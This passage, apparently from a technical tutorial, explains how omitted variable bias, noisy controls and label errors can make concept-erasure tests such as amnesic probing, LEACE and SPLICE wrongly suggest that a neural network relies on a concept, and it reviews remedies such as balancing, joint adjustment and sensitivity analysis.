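| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60%, except at 50% agreement |
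| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race | Below 60%, except at 50% agreement |

Accuracy fell faster when the agreement was higher. Someone applying the usual rule of amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that all four classifiers relied on the erased concept.

On the synthetic text, accuracy fell to chance even without any correlation, so omitted variables can't explain the drop in that case. Twenty deletions probably did enough general damage by themselves, which the random-direction comparison is meant to detect. MultiNLI is better evidence for omitted variable bias, because the classifier collapsed except when the correlation was zero.

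Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. At 80% agreement, the same as in the ten words, accuracy on the synthetic text began to drop at the seventh round. Changing a sentence's length then moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the erasure. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest, as a sanity check, testing that a removal method doesn't make a classifier start using a concept it had ignored.

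They conjecture that every method built on a probe will fail in similar ways. LEACE doesn't train a probe, but it gives the same wrong answer for the ten words. The tilted probe is therefore only one cause of the error, because linear guardedness itself requires changing the ending.

### Does the criticism apply to existing models?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, make two objections to this criticism. One is that the critics tested whether erasure stops a model from being fine-tuned to use a property, whereas these experiments are meant to explain an existing model. The other is that the critics studied only linear methods that remove a concept. Counterfactual methods, which change a concept's value from, say, singular to plural, might not have the same fault.

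The objection about fine-tuning only partly applies to Kumar and colleagues' work. In their main INLP experiments, they froze the classifier before the erasure, so the results show the effect of erasing a concept from an existing model. But they had trained each classifier for one narrow task, and a general language model might store its features differently. Their experiments show that amnesic probing can give a false positive, but not how often this happens with pretrained language models.

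The point about removal methods accurately describes what the critics had tested, including adversarial training, which is also a removal method. Canby and colleagues' own measurements on BERT favor counterfactual edits, but omitted variable bias affects those edits too. Suppose we turn the noun "decision" into a verb by moving its vector in the direction from the average noun to the average verb, which means subtracting (2, 1.2). The ending number falls from 1 to −0.2, and the score falls from 2 to −0.4. The score changes by 2.4 for a change of 2 in Z, which gives the biased slope of 1.2 again. A counterfactual edit avoids the bias only if it doesn't change the ending number.

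### How a network absorbs an omitted variable

The same bias can arise earlier, while a network is learning. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network that predicts a medical outcome, such as heavy drinking, from a brain scan. They assume that the outcome depends on the scan and on the person's age, and that the two effects add up:

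expected outcome = constant + f(scan) + k(age)

If researchers train a network on scans alone, the best it can learn, apart from the constant, is

f(scan) + the expected value of k(age) given the scan

The extra term is the omitted variable bias. Brain scans reveal a person's approximate age, so the network attributes part of the effect of age to the scan.

Removing age from the network after training can leave some of the bias in place. Suppose a scan is one number, X = A + N, where A is age and N is unrelated noise, both with variance 1. Let the outcome equal A, so the scan has no effect once age is fixed. A network trained on X learns to predict X/2, and subtracting the part that age predicts leaves N/2. This remainder is uncorrelated with age, but it should be zero because the scan's true effect is zero. The network learned the weight of 1/2 when age was missing from the analysis, and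 subtracting age later doesn't correct it.

Refitting does correct the bias in this example. Regressing the outcome on both the scan X and age A gives the scan a weight of 0. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, regressing the outcome on N, the part of the scan that age doesn't predict, gives N the same weight. The bias also disappears if the input determines the omitted variable exactly, as when that variable is a visible mark on the image.

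Pfeuffer and colleagues propose refitting the network's last layer with age included as a control, on data not used to train the earlier layers. They tested this on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They resampled the training data so that age predicted drinking, then measured AUC on test data where it did not.

| Training data and method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age balanced, no correction | 0.702 |
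| Age predictive, no correction | 0.614 |
| Age subtracted from the features, last layer refitted | 0.624 |
| LEACE applied to the features, last layer refitted | 0.642 |
| Age as a control, same data for both stages | 0.635 |
| Last layer refitted on balanced groups | 0.672 |
| Age as a control, separate data for the two stages | 0.686 |

LEACE did slightly better than the control variable when both used the same data for the two stages. Much of the difference between 0.642 and 0.686 may therefore come from splitting the data, which the researchers didn't try with LEACE. This table therefore doesn't show that control variables work better than LEACE.

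These methods estimate the effect of a scan on a real outcome, not whether a network relies on age. If a network predicts heavy drinking from signs of age in the scan, a medical researcher would call that contribution a bias, while someone studying the network would call it a fact about how the network works. In amnesic probing, the outcome is the score S, regardless of the correct answer.

One advantage of this difference is that when H is the final vector, nothing outside H affects the score, whereas many things outside a brain scan affect how much a person drinks. Every omitted variable is therefore somewhere in H, but most of these variables have no labels.

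### Balancing the examples

The remedies below can be tested on the two models from the regression analysis, which look the same under ordinary erasure. Model 1 computes S = 2C and Model 2 computes S = 1.2Z + 1.6U, where U is unrelated to C and Z. A good remedy should show no effect in Model 1 and a slope of 1.2 in Model 2, which is 36% of its output variance. The table gives the share of output variance that each edit changes.

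| Edit | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0% | 36% |
| Oracle erasure or LEACE | 36% | 36% |
| Mean projection | 40% | 40% |
| SPLICE, preserving the ending | 56% | 56% |
| LEACE fitted on balanced words | 0% | 36% |
| Joint adjustment for Z and C | 0% | 36% |

Balancing means choosing examples in which Z and C are uncorrelated, so that d is zero. Four of the ten words, "decision", "dog", "mention" and "eat", are enough because they cover each combination of part of speech and ending once. In these four words the ending has no covariance with the label, so LEACE fitted on them deletes only the label number. Applying this eraser to all ten words does not change Model 1's scores.

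We can instead keep all ten words and count "dog" and "mention" four times each. But those two unusual words then have as much influence as the other eight together, and the weighted sample is only about as informative as 6.4 equally weighted words.

The data used to fit the eraser must be balanced. If we fit the eraser on the original ten words and test it on the balanced four, it still subtracts 0.6Z from every ending number, and Model 1's scores still change by 1.2Z.

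Canby and colleagues used balancing in their study of whether BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects. In a phrase like "the boy with the keys", the subject is singular but the noun just before the verb is plural. They trained their checking probes on sentences selected so that the grammatical number of one noun didn't predict that of the other. They left the correlation between the two nouns' numbers in the data for the edits, because researchers can't always remove it in realistic settings.

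Balancing the data discards many more examples as the correlation between the concept and the feature rises. If the two agree in 80% of examples and each has two equally common values, a balanced subset can keep at most 40% of the data. At 99% agreement, it can keep at most 2%. With ten two-valued features as well as a two-valued concept, the subset needs examples of 2,048 combinations, and continuous features have to be divided into bins first. The rare examples where the concept and the feature disagree may also be unusual in other ways. For example, nouns without a typical noun ending tend to be short and common, so balancing the ending could strengthen the correlation between part of speech and word length.

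### Removing only the concept's share

Joint adjustment keeps all the data. Instead of regressing each number in H on Z alone, as oracle erasure does, we regress it on Z and C together,

H = αZ + γC + residual

and subtract only αZ. In the ten words, part of speech explains the whole label number and none of the ending number once the ending is in the regression. So α is (1, 0), and the edit leaves the ending alone.

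For a linear readout with weights w, the edit changes the score by (w·α)Z, where w·α is the slope on Z in a regression of S on Z and C. We can run that regression without editing anything, so the edit adds information only when the readout is nonlinear, as with ordinary oracle erasure.

This regression also helps explain a result from Holstege and colleagues' "he" and "she" experiment. After every erasure, stereotypically male professions were slightly less likely to get "he" than other professions with the same factual gender score. The omitted variable formula predicts this if the stereotype and factual scores are positively correlated. Erasure makes the total slope on the stereotype score zero, and factual gender still contributes a positive amount to it, so the stereotype score's own slope must be negative. The frozen readout of the ten words changed in the same way, from 2C to 2C − 1.2Z.

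Both balancing and joint adjustment give up linear guardedness on the original data, because they leave the ending intact and a simple rule can still use it to guess the part of speech of eight words out of ten. The usual check requires that a new probe do no better than a constant guess, so it would reject an edit that worked as intended. A better check is to train and test the new probe on balanced data, where the ending doesn't help. If the probe still beats a constant guess there, something other than the ending still carries the concept.

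Adjustment becomes less precise as the correlation grows. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated effect can be up to 1/√(1 − ρ²) times the error in the model's predictions, where ρ is the highest correlation between any function of one input and any function of the other. For the part of speech and the ending, ρ is 0.6 and the factor is 1.25. When the two agree 99% of the time, the factor is about 5.

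We can't control for everything else in H. If we control for the stored label number, it predicts Z perfectly and leaves no variation in Z to study. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) describes the same trade-off in research on how a property of a text, such as humor, affects its readers. A detailed representation of the rest of the text predicts readers' reactions well, but it may also nearly determine whether the text is humorous, which leaves few comparable texts with and without humor.

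Joint adjustment also requires a label for C on every example, and errors in those labels leave some of the bias uncorrected. Some correlated features are unsuitable as controls because the concept has some of its effect through them.

### Preserving chosen information

SPLICE looks like a more convenient solution, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that it allows more precise experiments on frozen models. We can set SPLICE to preserve the ending.

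In the ten-word example, this makes the error larger. SPLICE divides the remainder, C − 0.6Z, by 0.64 to bring its covariance with the ending back to 1, so Model 1's readout computes 3.125C − 1.875Z. Model 1 originally ignored part of speech, but its output now depends on part of speech even more than it did after LEACE.

Changing what the eraser preserves won't let us tell the two models apart if it still deletes the same direction. LEACE, mean projection and SPLICE all move each vector along σ, by a distance that doesn't depend on the readout. The score changes by w·σ times that distance, and w·σ is 1.2 for both models, so the first three edits in the table give identical results for Model 1 and Model 2. To tell the models apart, we have to delete a different direction, as balancing and joint adjustment do.

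SPLICE may still be useful for changing what a model does. Holstege and colleagues tested it on sentences that mention people in two professions, where the model has to work out which person a pronoun refers to. In two of three Llama models, SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other erasers did, and the gains were clearest when the right answer went against a gender stereotype.

Preserving a feature can exaggerate it. In a test on photographs, the researchers used SPLICE to erase smiling and preserve glasses, in data where the two agreed 90% of the time. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without. This exaggeration may be harmless or even helpful for a classifier that has to recognize glasses, but it's a poor basis for concluding what an existing model was using. The researchers also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in a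 model's middle layers, where it can distort the vectors too much.

### Training with control concepts

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, build the controls into training. They start with BERT and continue its training to get a second model whose representation should lack the concept they are studying, the treated concept, but keep others, the control concepts. The second model minimizes

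language-modeling loss + control loss − λ × treated loss

The control loss is low when a classifier can predict the control concept from the representation. The treated loss has a minus sign, so training pushes BERT towards representations from which a classifier can't predict the treated concept. That classifier is still trained to predict the concept, and the number λ sets how strongly BERT is trained against it.

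Feder and colleagues then train a classifier for the task, such as judging whether a review is positive, on each version of BERT. For each example, they add up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' predicted probabilities for each possible answer. The estimated effect of the concept is the average of these sums over all examples. If the probabilities of three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect for that example is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

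To check such estimates, they created sentences where they know the true effect. One set has 33,738 sentences about people's moods, built from 42 templates. Swapping a name and its pronouns changes only the person's gender, so the researchers can compare the estimate with the real change in the classifier's output. They used race as the control concept for gender, and gender as the control concept for race. They report that INLP, which has no control concepts, tends to overestimate effects, as we'd expect when a correlated feature pushes the output in the same direction as the concept.

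In the ten-word example, part of speech would be the treated concept and the ending would be the control. The two terms then conflict, because anything that predicts the ending perfectly also allows 80% accuracy on part of speech. If λ is small enough to leave the ending intact, a new readout can still compute 2C, and the estimated effect is correctly zero. If λ is large, training removes the part of the ending that goes with part of speech, and the method repeats LEACE's mistake. Adding a control concept therefore doesn't guarantee that training preserves it, so researchers have to check.

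Kumar and colleagues give further reasons for care with adversarial training, the general name for this kind of competition. On MultiNLI it reduced the classifier's use of negation words without eliminating it, and when they started from a classifier that ignored negation, adversarial training made it begin to use negation. The accuracy of the competing probe was a poor guide. It stopped falling at about the rate at which the concept and the correct answer agreed, because the task's own features still predicted the concept that well. A probe accuracy of 80% on the ten words would likewise be compatible with complete removal of the label number, but it wouldn't prove it. (Feder and colleagues use adversarial training before the classifier learns its task, which avoids a direct conflict with the task but not this ambiguity.)

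CausaLM also measures something different from amnesic probing. It compares two classifiers trained on two representations, so it belongs with the refitted tests. Because it ignores the sign of each difference between the classifiers' outputs, chance differences between the two training runs add to the estimate. Comparing two ordinary BERT models, trained in the same way but with nothing removed, would show how much these chance differences add.

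### Features nobody measured

All these remedies require a list of correlated features, but a network with thousands of numbers per vector will contain features that nobody thought to label. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured feature would have to be to account for the result. *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) provides a convenient version that rewrites the omitted variable formula in terms of shares of variance.

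Let R² be the share of the variance of S that Z explains. Describe the unmeasured feature by two numbers: x is the share of the variance of Z that it explains, and y is the share it explains of the variance in S that Z leaves over. If its influence has the same sign as the measured slope, it accounts for the whole slope when

y × x/(1 − x) = R²/(1 − R²)

The robustness value is the solution in which x and y are equal. For the ten-word example, R² is 0.36, so the right-hand side is 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625. Setting both x and y to 0.52 gives 0.52²/0.48, or about 0.56. An omitted feature would therefore remove the effect if it explained about 52% of the variance of part of speech and 52% of the remaining variance of the score. Weaker omitted features can remove smaller effects. The robustness value is 28% when R² is 10%, and 10% when R² is 1%.

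We can check this result because we know the omitted feature, the ending. It explains only 36% of the variance of part of speech, which is below 52%. But it explains all of the variance in the score that part of speech does not, and 1 × 0.36/0.64 is exactly 0.5625. A feature can thus explain a smaller share of one variable's variance than the robustness value and make up for it by explaining a larger share of the other's.

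That matters more for networks than for economics. Wages and illnesses depend partly on chance, so no omitted variable is likely to explain everything that is left. A score computed from the final vector has no such noise. If S is a weighted sum of the concept and other features, the other features' contribution explains all the variance that the concept doesn't, so y is 1. That contribution then removes the effect if it explains 36% of the variance of Z, the same figure as R², so the robustness value of 52% makes the result look safer than it is.

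We can measure how well all the other features together predict the concept. Suppose we believe that word endings, length, frequency and position are nearly all of those features. If they jointly explained only 10% of the variance of part of speech, they could not produce an R² of 0.36 by themselves, but they could if they explained 60%.

For nonlinear relationships, Lin and colleagues use a more general bound on the bias. The bound is the product of the error of the model that predicts the outcome, a measure of how few comparable texts there are, and two numbers for the assumed strength of the omitted information. They also report a robustness value, which divides the effect by the first two quantities and isn't on the same scale as the 52%.

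Researchers usually judge whether a hypothetical feature is plausible by comparing it with one they have measured. They calculate x and y for the measured feature, with any other measured features held fixed, and ask what an unmeasured feature of the same strength would do. Suppose someone who has never thought about word endings has data on word frequency. Frequency explains 10% of the variance of part of speech and 20% of what part of speech leaves unexplained in the score. The ratio of the two sides of the formula is then

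(0.20 × 0.10/0.90) / 0.5625 ≈ 0.04

Its square root, 0.2, is the share of the measured slope that such a feature would account for. Removing that share would reduce the slope from 1.2 to about 0.96. If both shares were three times as large, the slope would still be about 0.39. They would have to be slightly more than four times as large for the slope to fall to zero.

Word frequency is too weak a benchmark in this case, because the ending explains 3.6 times as much of the variance of part of speech and 5 times as much of the remaining variance of the score. A researcher using it might reasonably think that no overlooked feature is likely to be four times as strong as frequency, and so wrongly conclude that the model relies on part of speech. The benchmark depends on which features were measured, and people tend to measure the ones that are easy to label. It makes sense to use the strongest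 measured feature that the model could plausibly use for the task, and to report x and y along with the robustness value so that readers can try a stronger one.

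## When labels and controls measure badly

The remedies for correlated features assume that the recorded values are right. Errors in a correlated feature's recorded values leave some of the omitted variable bias in place, so a concept that the model ignores can still seem to matter. Errors in the label usually make a real effect look smaller, but they can also make an effect appear where there is none.

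The reliability, r, of a recorded variable is the share of its variance that comes from the quantity it is meant to measure. If the record is C plus unrelated noise with variance 0.25, r is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The model in this section computes S = C, half the score used so far, to keep the numbers simple. The slope of S on Z is 0.6 with nothing held fixed, and it should be 0 with the ending held fixed.

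### Holding a noisy measure fixed

Suppose a researcher has only X, a noisy record of the ending number, and regresses S on Z and X. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the slope on X depends only on the part of X that part of speech doesn't predict. This part consists of the residual ending, with a variance of 0.64, and all of the noise, with a variance of (1 − r)/r. The slope on X is the first variance divided by the sum of the two, which is 0.64r/(1 − 0.36r). The effect that X fails to account for stays with part of speech:

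false slope on Z = 0.6(1 − r)/(1 − 0.36r)

| Reliability of X | Endings misread | False slope on Z | Share of the bias left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 0.17 | 28% |
| 0.64 | 10% | 0.28 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.37 | 61% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 100% |

The second column applies when the record, like C, is always 1 or −1 and its errors are random. If a share q of the endings is misread, the reliability is (1 − 2q)². Misreading one ending in ten therefore leaves almost half the bias.

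Balancing the examples doesn't avoid the problem. If a researcher balances the words on recorded endings that are wrong 10% of the time, the true ending still has a slope of 0.28 on part of speech, the same as in the table.

A noisy control removes a smaller share of the bias when the feature it measures is strongly correlated with the concept, because less of that feature's variation is independent of the concept and the noise is larger relative to what remains. If the correlation between Z and C is 0.9 instead of 0.6, a control with a reliability of 0.8 leaves 57% of the bias, and the false slope is 0.51.

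Controls in amnesic probing can be unreliable even if nobody has made a mistake. A control has to hold fixed the number that the model computes, and the researcher's definition of the feature may not match it. For example, if the researcher records the endings -ion, -ness and -ment, but the model also treats -ity and -ance as typical noun endings, then even a perfectly accurate record is a noisy measure of the model's feature.

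### Is a poor control better than none?

Economists call a variable that stands in for an unavailable one a proxy. McCallum (1972), in *Relative Asymptotic Bias from Errors of Omission and Measurement*, and Wickens (1972), in *A Note on the Use of Proxy Variables*, compared the bias from using a poor proxy with the bias from leaving it out. Aigner (1974), in *MSE dominance of least squares with errors-of-observation*, says they advise always using the proxy to minimize bias in large samples. The table is consistent with this advice, since every false slope in it lies between 0 and 0.6. Carson (1983), in *On the Use of Ordinal and Dummy Explanatory Variables*, notes that the result holds only under restrictions on how the variables are correlated, and that, according to Aigner, using the proxy also gives a smaller mean squared error except in a limited range of cases.

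Without these restrictions, adding an imperfect control doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2018), in *Poorly Measured Confounders Are More Useful on the Left*, cite Frost (1979), *Proxy variables and specification bias*, for this warning. Suppose annotators rate how noun-like each ending is, but knowing that a word is a noun sways them, so their rating is C + Z. Then C equals the rating minus Z, and the regression gives part of speech a slope of −1, which is further from the truth than the 0.6 we get with no control.

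Even a perfect control can make the estimate worse if another feature is left out. Let S = C − D, where D is a second feature that also has a slope of 0.6 on Z and is otherwise unrelated to C. With neither feature controlled, their biases cancel, and part of speech correctly gets a slope of 0. Holding C fixed removes only the bias from C, so part of speech gets a false slope of −0.6.

It is best to use every available record of a feature. Bollinger and Minier (2015), in *On the Robustness of Coefficient Estimates to the Inclusion of Proxy Variables*, prove that including every proxy minimizes the remaining bias in the other slopes, and that any bias left by using only some of them is in the same direction. In the running example, one record with a reliability of 0.5 leaves a false slope of 0.37, two with independent errors leave 0.26, and four leave 0.17. The proof assumes that the proxies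 are related to the other variables only through the feature they measure, so it does not cover the swayed annotators.

Because a noisy control biases the slope in a fixed direction, the estimate still puts a bound on the true slope. If adding the control lowers the slope from 0.6 to 0.37, a perfect control would have lowered it further, so the true slope is at most 0.37.

A neural network's representation may itself contain a clean version of the feature, so we can also train a linear probe to predict X from H and hold the probe's prediction fixed instead of X. With enough data, the prediction excludes noise that is unrelated to H. In the ten-word model, the prediction is exactly C, and the false slope disappears. If H stores the feature less clearly, the probe will also use the stored part of speech, and its prediction will no longer be a clean control. The probe also has to be trained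 on separate examples, or it will partly fit the noise.

### More data makes the false result more certain

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days. Across 120 days, their correlation was 0.49, and it fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, only lowered the correlation to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, the analysis using ratings found a statistically significant link between ice cream and drowning 92% of the time.

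They then calculated how often such false positives occur in situations typical of different fields. The usual significance test should produce one 5% of the time. In this table, "correlation" means the control's correlation with both the predictor and the outcome, and "reliability" means the reliability of both the control and the predictor.

| Observations | Correlation | False positives at reliability 0.4 | At reliability 0.8 |
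|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The rate rises with the number of observations, even though the correlations get weaker, because a larger sample makes the estimate settle more precisely on the wrong value. The rate is highest at intermediate reliabilities, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. A very poor measure is too noisy for the test to detect any effect, and a very good one leaves little bias to detect.

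This is a problem for experiments on language models, which often use huge samples. In the running example, with a control of reliability 0.8, the false slope of 0.17 is more than ten standard errors from zero with only 1,000 words. Even with a reliability of 0.99, there is a false slope of 0.009, which is more than seven standard errors from zero with 10,000 words. When controls are imperfect, a small p-value is therefore almost no evidence about whether a model uses the concept. The size of the slope is more informative, because a slope of 0.009 is too small to matter.

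Noisy measures can also make one feature look like two. Suppose a model uses one feature, and two sets of labels each record it with a reliability of 0.8. A regression on both sets gives each a slope of 0.44, so a researcher might report that the model uses two separate concepts. Westfall and Yarkoni found this pattern in personality research. Some traits, such as extraversion, are measured by two different questionnaires, and psychologists think the trait is the same in both. In ordinary regressions on data from 604 people, both versions of such a trait often seemed to predict the same behavior independently. When they used a model that allowed for measurement error, this almost never happened.

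That kind of model estimates reliability from several measures of each trait. With only one measure, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend assuming a range of reliabilities and reporting how the conclusion changes. The formulas in Pei and colleagues make this easy for a single control. Let θ = (1 − r)/(1 − R²), where r is the assumed reliability and R² is the share of the control's variance that Z explains. Then

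corrected slope = (slope with the control − θ × slope without it)/(1 − θ)

For the slope of 0.37 in the running example, R² is 0.18. The corrected slope is 0.29 at an assumed reliability of 0.8, 0.14 at 0.6, and 0 at 0.5. A researcher could then write that the model seems to rely on part of speech only if the record of endings has a reliability above 0.5, and readers can judge whether it does. *Bounding the Effects of Proxy Variables on Regression Coefficients* (Pratt and Krasker, 1986) similarly starts from a minimum correlation between the proxy and the true variable and derives the range in which the true slopes must lie.

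### Predicting the feature from the label

A slope that hardly moves when a control is added is weak evidence that the feature wasn't causing a problem, though researchers often draw that conclusion from it. Pei and colleagues show that the slope will also hardly move if the control is too noisy to adjust for the feature.

They recommend regressing the doubtful feature on the variable of interest, instead of using the feature to help predict the outcome. Noise in a predictor pulls its slope towards zero, but unrelated noise in the variable being predicted only makes the slope less precise. In the running example, regressing X on part of speech gives a slope of 0.6 on average, whatever the reliability. With a reliability of 0.5 and a sample of 100 words, that slope would be nearly five standard errors from zero. Economists call this a balancing test because it checks whether the feature is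 evenly spread across values of the variable of interest.

Pei and colleagues calculated how often the balancing test should detect a problem in samples of 100, and how often a formal test of whether adding the control changes the slope should detect one. When noise made up 85% of the variance in the control that the variable of interest didn't explain, the calculated detection rate never rose above 65% for the test of the change, but reached practically 100% for the balancing test at the largest imbalances. In simulations, the balancing test matched the calculation, while the test of the change did worse than calculated for moderate imbalances and better for large ones.

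The same difference appears in real data on the wages of 1,773 young men. Each extra year of education went with about 6% higher pay. Holding fixed the mother's education, whether the family had a library card, and the man's height changed the slope only from 0.061 to 0.059, even though education predicted these controls. Each extra year went with a quarter of a year more education for the mother and a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of a library card. Family background was clearly tied to education, and the available measures were too crude to adjust for it.

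For an erasure test, the check is to ask **whether the concept label predicts the suspected feature**:

1. List features that the model could plausibly use for the task, such as word ending, length, frequency and position. Rough measures will do.
2. Regress each one on the concept label, using the examples that will fit the eraser.
3. If a slope is clearly different from zero, treat the feature as something the eraser will alter, even if adding it as a control hardly changes the result.

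The slope in step 2 is d in the omitted variable formula. It means that a drop after erasure can't yet count as evidence that the model relies on the concept, though it doesn't show that the model uses the feature, which depends on b.

The check has its own weaknesses. In a large dataset almost every feature will have a detectable slope, so the size of the slope matters here too. A feature with a slope of 0.02 and a weight of 1 in the readout adds only 0.02 to the slope of S on Z. Some kinds of measurement error also distort the slope. If 10% of two-valued endings are wrong at random, the slope falls from 0.6 to 0.48, because each error replaces the true value with the opposite one. Pei and colleagues find that errors of this kind make the balancing test less powerful, though it still did better in the cases they simulated. The annotators who let part of speech sway their ratings would produce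 a slope of 1.6 instead of the true 0.6.

### Random errors in the concept label

Now suppose the endings are right, but a random 10% of the nouns have the label "verb" and a random 10% of the verbs have the label "noun". The reliability of the label is again 0.64.

Oracle erasure subtracts whatever the recorded label predicts, and a noisy label predicts less. The share of the output variance that erasure changes shrinks in proportion to the label's reliability r, here 0.64, from 36% to 36% × 0.64 = 23%. Erasure also leaves 1 − r = 36% of the original distance between the average noun and the average verb. The usual check will miss this if the new probe is trained on the same faulty labels, because the erased vectors have no covariance with them. A probe trained on correct labels would still find the concept.

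Controls make the effect of label errors worse. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, gives the formula for a label with added noise:

measured slope = true slope × signal/(signal + noise)

Here "signal" is the variance of the part of the concept that the controls don't predict. Suppose a model computes S = Z and the label has a reliability of 0.8, so the noise has a variance of 0.25. With nothing held fixed, the measured slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8. With the ending held fixed, the signal drops to 0.64 and the slope to 0.72. The ending also gets a false slope of 0.17, even though the model ignores it. If we know that the signal is at least two-thirds of the signal and noise combined, the true slope is between 1 and 1.5 times the measured one.

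LEACE is much less sensitive to random errors. *LEACE* proves that the label affects the eraser only through the directions along which H covaries with the label, not through the strength of the covariance. For nouns and verbs, there is only one such direction, that of the vector σ. Random errors shorten σ but don't change its direction. In the formula r(h) = h − σẑ/R², a 10% error rate multiplies σ and ẑ by 0.8 each and R² by 0.64, so these factors cancel and the eraser doesn't change.

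For a concept with many values, we can describe the errors in a confusion matrix. It has a row for each true tag, listing the probability of each recorded tag. The covariances of H with the recorded tags are the covariances with the true tags multiplied by this matrix. LEACE is unchanged if two conditions hold:

- Among examples with the same true tag, the errors are unrelated to the representation.
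- The confusion matrix is invertible, which means that the errors haven't merged any of the tags beyond recovery.

The second condition fails if, for example, an annotator labels every auxiliary verb as an ordinary verb. The two kinds of verb then have identical rows, so LEACE can leave the difference between them in the representation.

All of this assumes an eraser fitted on unlimited data. With a limited sample, a shorter σ is harder to tell from chance covariances, so the researcher needs roughly 1/r times as many examples for an equally good estimate, or about 1.6 times as many with 10% errors.

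The earlier advice to multiply the LEACE result by the probe's R² before comparing concepts also fails when the labels contain random errors. In the ten-word model, H predicts the true label perfectly, but random errors in 10% of the labels lower R² to 0.64, so the multiplication turns the correct 36% into 23%. A researcher can't tell from R² alone whether the model stores the concept unclearly or the labels are wrong.

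### Labels that pick up another feature

Errors are more dangerous when they depend on something else that the model represents. Suppose Z and C are uncorrelated, so that erasing the true concept would not affect a model that reads only C. But the recorded label is L = Z + 0.5C, because the ending partly influenced whoever assigned it. L has a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 0.5 with S, so oracle erasure changes 0.5²/1.25 = 20% of the output variance. If H stores both Z and C, LEACE also changes 20%. The test therefore comes out positive even though the model doesn't use part of speech and the ending is uncorrelated with it.

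A single wrong label can also have a large effect in the original ten words. The table shows the share of the output variance that each eraser changes when a tagger labels nine of the ten correctly.

| Labels | Oracle erasure | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 36% | 36% |
| "mention" tagged as a noun | 67% | 80% |
| "eat" tagged as a noun | 17% | 25% |

The verb "mention" ends like a noun, so mislabeling it ties the label more closely to the ending, and erasing the label removes more of the information the model uses. Mislabeling "eat" does the opposite. Both taggers are 90% accurate, so we can't tell from accuracy alone how much the errors change the result, or in which direction. LEACE's protection fails here because the errors are related to the representation.

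Automatic taggers are likely to make mistakes like the one with "mention". A tagger predicts part of speech from a word's form and context, the same cues available to a language model. When these cues are misleading, the tagger will tend to follow them, so its labels will reflect the cues as well as part of speech.

The scrubbing results on LLaMA and Pythia depend on labels of this kind. Belrose and colleagues produced them with spaCy, a language-processing program, on samples of about four million tokens from each family's training text or a replication of it. They don't report how often the tagger was wrong on this text, some of which is computer code, where "noun" and "verb" hardly apply. Random errors would matter little, since they used LEACE and had plenty of data. But errors that correlate with word endings, or with whether the text is code or prose, would cause the eraser to remove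 those features too. This could have made the reported damage larger or smaller, and we can't tell which without checking a sample of the labels.

A researcher can tag a sample of several hundred words by hand, including enough words with the rarer tags, and compare the results with the tagger's output to get the confusion matrix. It is more important to check whether any suspected feature predicts the tagger's mistakes among words with the same true tag. If verbs with noun-like endings are tagged "noun" more often than other verbs, the errors aren't random. The researcher can also run the tagger on text that people have already annotated, fit one eraser on each set of tags, and compare how much the two erasers change the model's output.

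If the errors do follow a feature, holding that feature fixed can correct for them. In the example with L = Z + 0.5C, regressing S on L and C gives the label the correct slope of 0. But this only works if C is measured well. If the measure of C has a reliability of 0.5, the label's slope is still 0.22, compared with 0.4 when C is left out.

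## Choosing which other concepts to hold fixed

Holding more features fixed can make the result worse, even if every label and control is free of errors. A bad control is a variable that distorts the estimated effect when held fixed. The usual example is occupation, in a study of how much a college degree raises pay. Degrees help people get office jobs, which pay better, so comparing only office workers leaves out part of the degree's effect. The comparison is also biased, because someone who got an office job without a degree probably has some other advantage.

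The best-known rule for avoiding bad controls comes from the economists Angrist and Pischke. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, quote it: good controls already had their values when the variable of interest got its own, and bad controls are themselves outcomes. Cinelli and colleagues object that this rule rejects some harmless controls and lets in some harmful ones. They use causal diagrams instead, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first may directly change the second. Only three patterns matter here:

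- **Chain, Z → M → S.** M is a mediator, a variable through which the concept acts. Holding M fixed blocks the effect of Z on S.
- **Fork, Z ← word → C.** The choice of word determines both its part of speech and its ending. If the model reads the ending, holding C fixed blocks a misleading link between Z and S, which is why joint adjustment for the ending worked.
- **Collider, Z → K ← C.** K depends on both Z and C. Z and C can be unrelated in the data as a whole and become related once we hold K fixed.

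A good set of controls blocks every misleading path between the concept and the score, leaves the concept's real effects alone, and opens no new paths.

### When the model computes the feature from the concept

Model 2 from the earlier comparison computes S = 1.2Z + 1.6U, where U is unrelated to part of speech, so its true slope on part of speech is 1.2. Suppose a middle layer computes M = 0.6Z + 0.8U, and the readout doubles M. M could be an estimate of whether the word can be the subject of the sentence, which depends partly on its part of speech.

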